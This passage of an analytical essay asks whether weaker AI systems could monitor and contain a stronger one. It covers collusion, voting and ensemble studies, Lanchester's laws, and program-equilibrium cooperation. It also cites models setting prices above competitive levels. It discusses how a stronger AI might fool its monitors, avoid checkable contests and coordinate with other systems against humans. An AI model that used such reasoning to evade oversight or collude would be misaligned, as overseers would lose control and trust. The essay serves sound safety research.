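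She also argues that the case for AI risk seems to prove too much. She rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems. A corporation pursues goals, can do things far beyond any individual, and seeks money and influence. Nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals humanity would choose. By the same logic, corporations should have taken control of the future from humans long ago, yet most people regard them as a source of serious but manageable problems.

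Defenders of the original argument can say that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace argues that they then have to include these limits in the argument and show that AI systems lack them. The first reply is easier to use, because a company planning a massacre would need thousands of employees to go along with it, and some would refuse or call a journalist. A company staffed by copies of one AI system would lack that safeguard.

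The history of corporations is also less reassuring than the comparison implies. The East India Company came to rule Bengal, where no state was strong enough to stop it. In the 2019 argument, Russell gave the fossil-fuel companies as a present-day case, saying that they had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and run a campaign that outwitted the rest of the human race. LeCun thought that such cases call for better laws and incentives, which societies have always had to adjust as problems appeared. Corporations seem controllable when governments are stronger than they are and rivals watch them closely. That supports Barak's view that relative power is what counts, but it gives no reason to expect the balance of power to maintain itself.

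### What the case needs

The argument first requires that greater numbers can make up for lower individual capability. Barak wrote that he was not thinking of superintelligences as individual units, and that he expected the total intelligence a group controls to be roughly proportional to its compute. This seems reasonable for work that can be divided up, such as checking a million lines of code for flaws, but it is false for a game of chess against Stockfish, since a thousand beginners voting on each move would still lose. Whether weaker systems could contain a stronger one depends on how much of the defence is like checking code and how much is like playing chess. Models of numbers against quality are attempts to estimate this.

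The defenders must also be loyal. Karnofsky, in the Cold Takes essay, calls the balance of power a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI, but thinks it fails if the AI systems share goals of their own and are willing to coordinate against us. In such *collusion*, AI systems cooperate against the humans they are meant to serve, and each defector both weakens the defence and strengthens the attack. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of compute defends against 1 per cent. If a tenth of the defenders change sides, 9 per cent faces 2 per cent, and the highest ratio the defence can survive falls from 10 to 4.5. If half change sides, 5 per cent faces 6 per cent, and the defence fails even at a ratio of 1.

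Barak's answer is to train systems to follow detailed written rules in ways ordinary people would find reasonable, and to have models monitor one another. In March 2026 he called the lack of significant scheming or collusion among models perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it made this monitoring possible. He also warned that if models began to scheme, researchers would find it hard even to measure how well aligned they were. Barak expects companies to spend more on alignment because customers need systems that do as they are told. A reader objected that a system only pretending to be loyal would look just as useful until it was too late to replace it, so commercial pressure may help less than Barak hopes.

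Finally, the defence works only if no hostile system is too far ahead. A more capable system gets more out of each unit of compute, so its lead multiplies the attackers' side of the inequality. With 10 per cent defending against 1 per cent and an offence–defence ratio of 2, the defence holds only if the hostile system gets less than five times as much out of its compute as the defenders get out of theirs. One reader thought hostile systems would usually have the lead, because companies that take care over alignment lose some speed and performance.

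Defenders would have more time to respond if the stronger system gained its lead slowly. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a takeover in which an AI system first spends time gathering power and resources. Other systems might notice missing money or strange network traffic and stop it. But the post also describes a faster route, in which a system becomes dangerous inside the laboratory, during development or shortly afterwards. Such a system might be superhuman at hacking, for example, without being a general superintelligence. Defenders elsewhere would see nothing at that stage, so the company would need loyal systems monitoring the new one from the start of training.

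## When numbers make up for lower ability

Barak's inequality treats defence as additive, so twice the compute gives twice the protection. This underestimates the benefit of numbers for some tasks and greatly overestimates it for others. Only one of a thousand mediocre locksmiths needs to get lucky to open a safe, but a thousand mediocre surgeons can't operate on a patient better than one good surgeon. Simple models of voting, repeated attempts and combat show how much the benefit of numbers depends on the way separate efforts combine.

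### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose 25 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85

If 101 voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 25 is right only about 15 per cent of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure. This matters when weaker AI systems monitor a stronger one, because a system trying to deceive its monitors would look for the cases they usually get wrong.

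The calculation also assumes that the voters make different mistakes. Suppose each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but everybody gets the same fifth of the questions wrong. Each voter must then be right 75 per cent of the time on the other questions. Twenty-five voters would get nearly all of those right, for a total of about 80 per cent, and a million voters would do no better.

Copies of one AI system are likely to share mistakes because they have the same training, but different systems share them too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined 330 maths problems that 67 models from 21 providers had all attempted. Every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2 per cent), so no method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting, could have scored above 94.8 per cent. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted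 that all of them would fail on only 2.3 per cent of the problems, so checking models only in pairs would have underestimated how often they all fail together.

Seventeen cases is a small sample, and some could be errors in the answer key. But the models also shared failures on programming tasks (7.9 per cent) and on graduate science questions without multiple-choice options (12.7 per cent). Chen concludes that the gains come from models that fail on different questions, and that simply adding models does little.

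Voting can also waste the best member's ability. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, a majority vote of twelve models was right 88.0 per cent of the time. The best model alone scored 88.3 per cent at about a tenth of the cost. In the vote, the weaker models could outvote it. Even the best possible committee, which nobody could have identified beforehand, reached only 89.4 per cent.

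### Many attempts and a reliable check

The locksmiths don't need a majority. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | 30 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
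| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system with a tenth of the ability, measured this way, needs about ten times as many attempts. It also needs a reliable way to tell which attempt worked. Someone trying to open a safe can see whether the door has opened, but a bad military plan can look much like a good one until somebody tries it.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56 per cent, counting a bug as fixed if at least one attempt passed the project's tests. The best system of the time, which used two stronger models, fixed 43 per cent in a single attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt by Claude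 3.5 Sonnet, 29.6 per cent against 26.7, and cost about a fifth as much. The stronger models would presumably have improved with more attempts too, so the result shows what a large advantage in numbers can do but is weaker evidence about a contest in which both sides can keep trying.

It also suggests a limit. If each attempt had had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Some remained, so the bugs must have varied a great deal in difficulty. A bug with a 1 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt would have had about a 92 per cent chance of being fixed within 250, so most of the bugs that remained were probably harder than that.

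Brown and colleagues also found that extra attempts helped little without a reliable way to pick out the right answer. With 100 attempts at each of a set of maths problems, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer for 82.9 per cent of them, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.4 per cent. But when the researchers used a majority vote or a scoring model to pick the final answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

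### Lanchester's laws

A model of repeated attempts leaves out an opponent who hits back. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester developed equations for fights in which both sides take losses. His linear law applies to combat that is a series of duels, as between lines of spearmen, where extra soldiers have to wait their turn. An army's strength is then its numbers multiplied by each soldier's fighting ability.

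His square law applies when every soldier can shoot at any enemy, so that several can attack one. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of soldiers on each side, and let α and β be the rates at which each side's soldiers put enemies out of action:

d*A*/d*t* = −β*B*
d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

Dividing one equation by the other gives α*A* d*A* = β*B* d*B*, so α*A*² − β*B*² stays constant throughout the battle. Side *A* wins if this quantity is positive. An army's effectiveness rises with the square of its numbers but only linearly with its fighting ability, according to *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils*, a guide to modelling catastrophes.

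| Weaker side's ability per unit | Numbers needed to match, linear law | Numbers needed to match, square law |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 9 times as many | 3 times as many |
| One hundredth | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |
| One ten-thousandth | 10,000 times as many | 100 times as many |

The square law helps a weaker side only if its units can all fight at once. Suppose 300 weak units face 100 units that are nine times as effective. If all 300 fight at once, the two sides are evenly matched. If the stronger side can fight them one at a time in three groups of 100, it destroys every group and loses only about 18 of its own units.

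*Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* contrasts two kinds of battle that occur among animals. In one, the animals fight separate duels, and individual ability may decide the outcome. In the other, members of the larger group gang up on isolated opponents. According to *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, a review of conflicts between animal groups, the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups tend to spread out more, and groups that are spread out win less often. In the review's mathematical model, the difficulty of coordinating can cancel the whole advantage of numbers.

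These laws also assume that each side loses its units a few at a time, so they don't cover weapons that disable thousands at once. AI systems may be unusually vulnerable to such weapons. If a stronger system finds an input that takes over one copy of a weaker system, the same input will probably work on every other copy, so a million copies could be as easy to defeat as one.

### Zero and nearly zero

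A cow has no chance of doing what would give a herd control over its future. In the formula for repeated attempts, *p* is zero, so a larger herd does no better than a smaller one.

Moderately capable AI systems would be in a different position if they had even a small chance of finding a flaw in a network, noticing a forged record or designing a vaccine. Language, one of Vinding's changes from zero to one, gave humans their first chance at many of these tasks, and current AI systems have learned it too. But a weaker system could still have no chance at a task that a stronger one can do.

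A model's size alone does not determine whether more attempts can make up for lower ability. Brown and colleagues gave models competition programming problems. Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 0.02 per cent of them in one attempt and 7.1 per cent in 10,000. The Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, solved none in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen less code in training. After 10,000 failures, a model may still have some chance of success, but nobody could plan a defence that relies on it.

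Dividing a task into steps that can be checked can make a weak system far more likely to finish it. Suppose a job has ten steps and the system has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of doing the whole job in one go is one in ten billion. If someone can check each step before the next begins, 50 attempts at each step, or 500 in all, give about a 95 per cent chance of finishing. So the length of a task matters less than whether the work can be checked partway through.

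### Kasparov against the World

Chess allows very little checking of this kind, because a move that looks sound can turn out to be a mistake twenty moves later. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. Anatoly Karpov, an earlier champion, easily beat a similar crowd in 1996.

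This time the organisers gave the World Team more help. Four young experts recommended moves, and voters had 18 hours to discuss and choose each one. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, kept a tree of possible continuations, and other players added suggestions and refutations to it. Some of these players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, were much stronger than she was. On move ten she persuaded the voters to choose a move that nobody had tried in a recorded game, and they followed all her recommendations from then until move fifty.

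Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. Later computer analysis found that the World Team could still have drawn after its fiftieth move. Four moves later the team gave up a pawn, again on Krush's advice, when either of two queen moves would have kept the draw.

The World Team did far better than most of its members could have done alone, mainly because the voters listened to a small group of strong players, who used computers and a shared record of everyone's analysis. The number of votes mattered less. The slow pace also helped, because it gave the team time to argue about every move. Kasparov had an advantage too, since he was reading the team's public forum. A capable AI system would have reason to read its opponents' discussions in the same way.

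### Teams of AI agents

Experiments with teams of AI agents usually test whether several agents do better than one with the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams either had a coordinator, discussed the problem as equals, combined both approaches, or worked separately until a final step put their answers together. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave every arrangement the same tools and roughly the same total compute.

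| Task | Success of one agent | Best kind of team, relative to one agent | Worst kind of team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial work was easy to divide. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the effects on the business, and a coordinator then combined their findings. The planning task came from the video game Minecraft, where making a stone wall takes a few steps in a fixed order. A team split this into looking up the recipe, checking the materials and making the wall, although only making the wall needed its own agent. The agents then used much of their budget sending messages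 to each other.

On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. The small differences on software and computer administration mean little, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for each. The large differences on finance and planning are much harder to attribute to chance. Extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time, which suggests that adding agents helps most when each one is fairly poor at a task that can be divided.

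Extra compute doesn't always make a team better than a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports no significant difference between a team of specialised roles and one agent with the same compute. Even with two to three times as much compute, the team only tied with the single agent. Barak's defenders might have a much larger advantage than this, but the result does show that the way a team organises itself can waste extra effort.

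Larger teams also have problems. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications, each agent had the least text to process when there were about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination added more text than the extra agents saved. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member's performance, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more. Compromising did, however, reduce the damage from misleading input.

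These experiments all used fairly small, simply organised teams, and better ways of organising them could change the results. People needed a long time to learn how to run large companies, and engineers have been building teams of AI agents for only a few years. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a thousand agents can do a thousand times as much as one.

### Weaker models against a stronger one

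Some experiments come closer to Barak's case by leaving the strongest model out of the team. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used predictions about real events from 70 AI forecasters, each consisting of one model with a particular prompt and set of information. They compared the forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, whose members had all answered the same questions. In each group, they tested whether two weaker forecasters combined could match the most accurate one. The combined forecast was a weighted sum, with weights learned from separate questions.

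In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. In all 16, at least one pair came within 5 per cent of the strongest forecaster's score. But each group had about 70 weaker pairs on average, so a user would need a good way to tell beforehand which pair to trust. Adding more forecasters did not reliably help, which fits Chen's finding that variety in mistakes matters more than numbers.

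*Diversity over Scale* (2026) had five small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters each, take turns improving programs for machine-learning competitions. Together they beat a model with 70 billion parameters by 16.7 per cent and came within 7.1 per cent of one with 122 billion. But they were not significantly better than the best of the five working alone. That small model was probably better at this work than the 70-billion-parameter one, so the team's lead over the larger model is weaker evidence for teamwork than it first appears. The main advantage of using the team was that nobody had to know in advance which small model was best.

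The method of combining models also matters. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) merges the probabilities that different models, or one model given different prompts, assign to a piece of text. This consistently beat the best individual model on several text-generation tasks, whereas the simple vote on medical questions did not. Defenders might therefore get more out of weaker systems than the voting result suggests, at least when the systems have different strengths and nobody is trying to fool them.

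The ability gaps in these experiments are also modest. The weaker forecasters could already forecast, and the small models could already write working programs. Two of them matching a better model is weak evidence that enough of them could match a system that thinks of attacks they would never consider.

### Which contests favour numbers

Finding flaws in software closely fits the model of repeated attempts. Defenders can divide a large program among many weak systems and test whether each suspected flaw is real. But attackers can divide the work too, and they need only one flaw. If a program has 20 flaws and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding each, their chance of finding all 20 is only about 36 per cent. Defenders do much better if they can fix the most dangerous flaws before anyone attacks.

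Monitoring is another task where numbers help, as Barak argued, but more monitors also raise more false alarms. If 1,000 monitors each wrongly flag one harmless action in 1,000, and their errors are independent, any given harmless action has a 63 per cent chance of being flagged by at least one. *The More the Better?* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in a financial review task. Teams caught more hidden errors than single agents with two of the four models tested, but raised more false alarms with three. The extra alarms are tolerable if someone can check them quickly, but a real attack might be missed among them if nobody has time to.

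Combined forecasts are well suited to predicting an opponent's next move, provided the opponent can't mislead all the forecasters in the same way. The work of developing a vaccine can be divided, and a trial can reliably check the result, but the trial may take months. A battle between drones would depend on factories and weapons as well as intelligence, and might follow something like the square law if one side could concentrate its forces.

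Strategy, negotiation and deception are closer to chess. Each step depends on the last, the opponent adapts, and a serious mistake may not show until too late to correct it. The World Team lost even with a day for each move, and defenders may have only minutes to stop a break-in. A stronger AI system would have good reason to seek such contests and avoid those in which thousands of weaker systems could check its work.

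Defenders can influence which kind of contest they face, especially while the stronger system is still working for them. A company could have the system work in small steps and have weaker systems check each step before the next begins. This would make it harder for the system to carry out a long plan that nobody else understood, but it would also slow the company's work.

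## Whether weaker AI systems would side with humans or with one another

Having weaker AI systems check a stronger one's work is useful only if the checkers report what they find. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky gives an example in which they wouldn't. One AI system designs very small machines and has the hidden goal of filling the universe with staples. Another, whose hidden goal is to make paperclips, checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can confirm that the commitment is real, it approves them, and people gain nothing from setting the two systems against each other.

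Yudkowsky also imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals in a world that still contains humans. He expects that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Humans could not join because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so can't tell which promises to trust. But he says that the deal over staples also excludes human-level intelligences. The moderately capable systems in premise 5 might be no better than we are at verifying such a commitment. His prediction is therefore a stronger objection to a balance among superintelligences, which is what Barak mostly imagines, than to using weaker systems as guards.

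### The prisoner's dilemma

In the 2023 debate, Hotz asked why the AI systems would all be on one side, given how often humans fight each other. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent parties would fight only if one could exterminate the other, because otherwise they would find a way to avoid the cost. The argument then turned to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs (A's first), the possible results are:

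| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting either way, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Hotz wrote on his geohot blog that he was 99 per cent sure two complex systems with limited time could not escape this result if they played only once. In the debate, he predicted that AI systems would betray and fight each other indefinitely, and he thought humans would be all right. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would have a very strong motive to find a way out and would be clever enough to find one.

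If Hotz is right, defection would also be a problem for a coalition against a rogue system, because each member would prefer the others to do the hard work. Hotz wants to spread AI widely so that no system can dominate, but owners who can't cooperate at all would struggle to unite against a system that tried to.

The dilemma depends on the players wanting different things. If both care only about the total payoff, cooperating is better for A whatever B does. When B cooperates, the total is 6 if A cooperates and 5 if A defects. When B defects, the totals are 5 and 2. This applies both to loyal systems working for the same people and to copies of a misaligned system that all want the same result. Hotz's argument therefore doesn't apply to Karnofsky's population of copies if they share a goal.

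It also depends on the game being played only once. Suppose there is a chance *w* of another round after each one, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates has an expected total of 3 ÷ (1 − *w*), and one who defects immediately has an expected total of 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *w* is at least one half. AI systems that dealt with each other all day while preparing a takeover would easily meet this condition. Dividing what they gained would be more like a single game, because a system that successfully betrayed its partners might never have to deal with them again.

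### Programs that can read each other's code

Players can cooperate even in a game played only once if they can inspect each other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a version in which each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by changing only their own.

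*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the simplest example CliqueBot. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switched to a different program, the remaining CliqueBot would defect and that player would get at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But CliqueBots written even slightly differently defect against each other.

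Barasz and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which holds that if a formal system can prove □*S* → *S*, where □*S* means "there is a proof of *S*", it can prove *S*.

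Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of *S*, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making *S* true. This reasoning proves that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true (□*S* → *S*). Löb's theorem then implies that *S* is provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. The result holds even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages, and no program can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs with limited computing resources.

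FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their improved program, PrudentBot, requires a second proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate into something worse and doesn't, but people don't feel obliged to infect their friends in return.

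People who can't read an AI system's code can't make their help depend on what the code will do, so they might be more like the virus than like another FairBot. But Barasz and colleagues add that one might well negotiate with a virus intelligent enough to predict its host's behaviour and act on the prediction. People can already do this to some extent by watching what a system does and withdrawing its access to computers if it misbehaves.

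### What a neural network would have to prove

Barasz and colleagues say their theorems do not yet mean that sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The theorems assume that agents can exchange code with perfect reliability and run computations that might take impossibly long. A modern AI system consists mostly of billions of parameters, and nobody can prove how it will behave in a complicated situation. Hotz expects that such proofs will never be possible for AI systems.

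Even short programs have been hard to analyse. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open tournament from 2013 in which each program received its opponent's code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three programs were ones that did not use it and played at random.

Hotz also says that his source code is the last thing he would show to someone he was negotiating with. An opponent could search it for weaknesses. To avoid this, each party could write a short, readable program to negotiate on its behalf, and the two programs could run somewhere that reveals only the result. The programs could then prove things about each other without either system exposing its own workings.

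But a proof about the negotiating programs does not show that their owners will keep the agreement. If the programs control the thing at stake, such as money in an account, they can carry out the agreement themselves. However, if they agree that two AI systems will not attack each other next year, both systems could ignore the agreement. A system that shared its own code would have a similar problem, because the other side would need to know that the system was really running that code.

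Whatever solved these problems for AI systems might also help people. In the debate, Hotz argued that if AI systems could verify each other's intentions, someone must have solved the alignment problem. A developer with a tool for confirming one AI system's commitment to another could also use it to check the system's commitment to its users. Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence could solve alignment, but he doesn't expect people to solve it first. If superintelligences solved it first and kept the method to themselves, it would help only them.

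### Many different systems or many copies

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different training and tasks, limiting what they remember and whom they can contact, and rewarding them for finding faults in each other's work. He made this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and returned to it in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). A conspiracy among many such systems is fragile because any one of them could report it to humans.

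If each system that hears of a plot independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that all stay silent is about 12 per cent for 20 systems (0.9²⁰) and about half a per cent for 50. Recruiting would also be dangerous, because a system could not easily tell whether another was willing to join or loyal to humans, or whether an invitation was real or a test by the developer. Systems from different companies would have few chances to examine each other, while each company could examine its own as often as it liked.

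Dividing the gains is another obstacle. Barasz and colleagues point out that it is easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to split a prize, when they lose it unless a majority accepts the split. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer A 60 per cent and keep 40. B can then offer C half, which leaves A with nothing. Whoever a split leaves out can make someone else a better offer, and with 20 systems there are many more possible majorities. In principle, humans could make such an offer.

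Drexler's argument is much weaker if the systems are copies of one model. They might then share a single 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot, so that either all 50 report it or none does, and the chance of silence is still 90 per cent. Copies may also overlook the same warning signs. Kokotajlo thinks rival AI factions may never appear, because the systems may all descend from one model or have very similar training. Copies could also use something like CliqueBot's rule, which requires them only to recognise each other and needs no difficult proofs.

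Similarity can also help humans. If training has made one copy loyal, the others are probably loyal too, and a stronger system would have trouble recruiting any of them. Using copies makes the defence more likely to either hold or fail completely. A mixture of systems is more likely to include some that side with the stronger system, but also more likely to include one that reports them.

### Horses on strike

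In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) thought it implausible that AI systems would naturally coordinate to defeat the checks that competition places on them. Kokotajlo replied in a discussion of the post that humans had ganged up on horses and farm animals, and that European powers had divided much of the world between them while still fighting each other. Hanson answered that horses are terrible at coordination compared with humans. He added that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

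Kokotajlo accepted the point about coordination and thought it supported his view. He argued that horses could have gone on strike for better working conditions even in the 1900s, but they weren't clever enough. He thought humans are similarly bad at coordinating compared with AI systems, which will have methods we lack, such as reading each other's code. He agreed that building the systems gives humans a huge advantage, but only if they use it to give the systems the right goals or to limit what they can do.

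Horses were once important enough to the economy for a strike to be effective. In the autumn of 1872, horse flu spread across North America and left most of the horses in many cities too ill to work. Streetcars stopped running and goods piled up at the docks. When a great fire broke out in Boston that November, men had to pull the fire engines themselves. But the horses didn't know how much people depended on them, and even if they had known, they couldn't have agreed to stop working together.

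Humans know how much AI systems depend on power stations and chip factories, and they can organise. But the people who would have to agree on a shutdown work for rival companies and governments, and many of them would lose money from it. AI systems might agree faster because they could exchange messages in seconds, but they would still have to work out whether to trust one another.

To answer Hanson's point about service, Kokotajlo imagined an island called Atlantis that hires European workers from 1500 onwards. Its religion forbids Atlanteans to understand European ideas, so by 1800 Europeans run nearly the whole economy and outnumber the islanders a hundred to one. He finds it very hard to believe that Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though the Europeans had arrived as servants. This shows that starting out as servants offers little protection against workers with their own interests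 and the power to pursue them. But the Europeans were never loyal to Atlantis, whereas developers are trying to build AI systems that are loyal to their users. Hanson and Kokotajlo would need to settle whether developers can succeed.

### Cows among rival farmers

AI systems could leave humans without power even if they failed to cooperate with one another. Rival farmers compete for land and customers and sometimes fight, but cows gain nothing from the rivalry. In 1892, large cattle companies in Wyoming hired gunmen to attack smaller ranchers whom they accused of stealing cattle. The two sides disagreed about who owned the animals, but both raised cattle for beef. Humans could likewise gain nothing from rivalry among AI systems if those systems all wanted the land and energy that people use.

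The stronger parties can also settle a dispute at the expense of a weaker party excluded from the negotiations. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, fourteen powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without any African ruler taking part.

Some weaker countries, such as Siam (now Thailand), did better out of such rivalries. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to respect the independence of central Siam because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Siam still had to give up large territories, but it was never a colony. Its government could negotiate, play one empire off against the other and reform its administration, which cows can't do.

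How long humans could do the same depends on what they can offer their allies. Early on, an AI system might badly need human help, such as legal permission or access to electricity. Kokotajlo expects this help to matter less as the systems become more powerful, until humans are more of a burden than an asset to their allies. He also expects AI factions to find it easier to win human support with false promises than with true ones.

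Weaker AI systems might nevertheless have their own reason to protect humans. Developers replace models quickly, so a system that is useful now will probably be obsolete soon. If the strongest systems could take everything from people who had fallen behind, an older system might expect to be next, and so might prefer rules that protect everyone. It would lose this reason to resist a newer system if the newer one could credibly promise to spare it.

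### Experiments with language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could use program equilibrium in practice. They first gave models the code of 239 programs for repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when they removed the programs' names and comments, and 84 per cent when they also replaced every other name in the code with a meaningless string.

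This accuracy is impressive, but an AI conspirator would need to do better. If it had to judge 20 partners, with an independent 88 per cent chance of being right about each, it would judge them all correctly only 8 per cent of the time. Newer models are probably more accurate, but these were short scripts, which are far easier to read than a neural network.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, but some aimed only for a high score, some aimed for a high score without exploiting anyone, and some were instructed to deceive where it helped. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

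The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately and did not do much better than their opponents overall. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match, then relied more on earlier play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that cooperated when their opponents did. This fits how repeated games work, since players can cooperate in them without proving anything about each other's code.

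The researchers also used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. The same model, with the same three aims, produced different winners in different games. The population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents that pursued only their own score took over every time in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

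Kimi K2 agents with different instructions pursued different strategies, so sharing a model does not guarantee that copies will act as one party. But instructions about how to play a game are a shallow difference. If the model had a hidden goal, copies with different instructions might still share it.

Glass tested strategies written in plain English in a game closer to the situation of humans and a stronger AI system. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally or takes them all, and the other player has no say. The dictator first reads the other player's strategy, and the players later swap roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read nine strategies in pairs and decided what each would do. Because Glass assumed that extra units are worth less to a player who already has many, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one.

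The best strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last because only one other strategy shared with it. The one that always shared came second to last because several conditional strategies took everything from it, similar to how PrudentBot takes advantage of unconditional cooperators.

A strategy that Glass calls Chivalry treated each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. An exploiter gains a fifth as much by taking from one unconditional sharer as it loses when one Chivalry player refuses to share with it, so two Chivalry players are enough to make exploiting ten unconditional sharers unprofitable. A weaker AI system that followed Chivalry on behalf of humans would be the sort of ally that premise 5 rules out.

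The threat works only because exploiters will later need something from the protectors. A system that was already self-sufficient would lose nothing by taking from everyone. Glass also chose the strategies and banned secret signals that conspirators could use to recognise each other, so the tournament shows which rules do well in an open society, not which ones an AI system would choose in private.

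Agents can also cooperate at a third party's expense without conspiring. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Customers would have paid more as a result, although each model set prices only to earn money for its own firm.

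## How far ahead the strongest system would be

A loyal guard is of little use against a far more capable system. If the strongest AI system were only a few months ahead of its rivals, people could probably use those rivals to check its work and help resist it. With a large enough lead, even the rivals might be in the position of the cows. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how large a lead to expect in 2008 on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might pull far ahead of the rest, while Hanson expected many projects to improve together because he thought most innovations are small and spread quickly.

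### A brain in a basement

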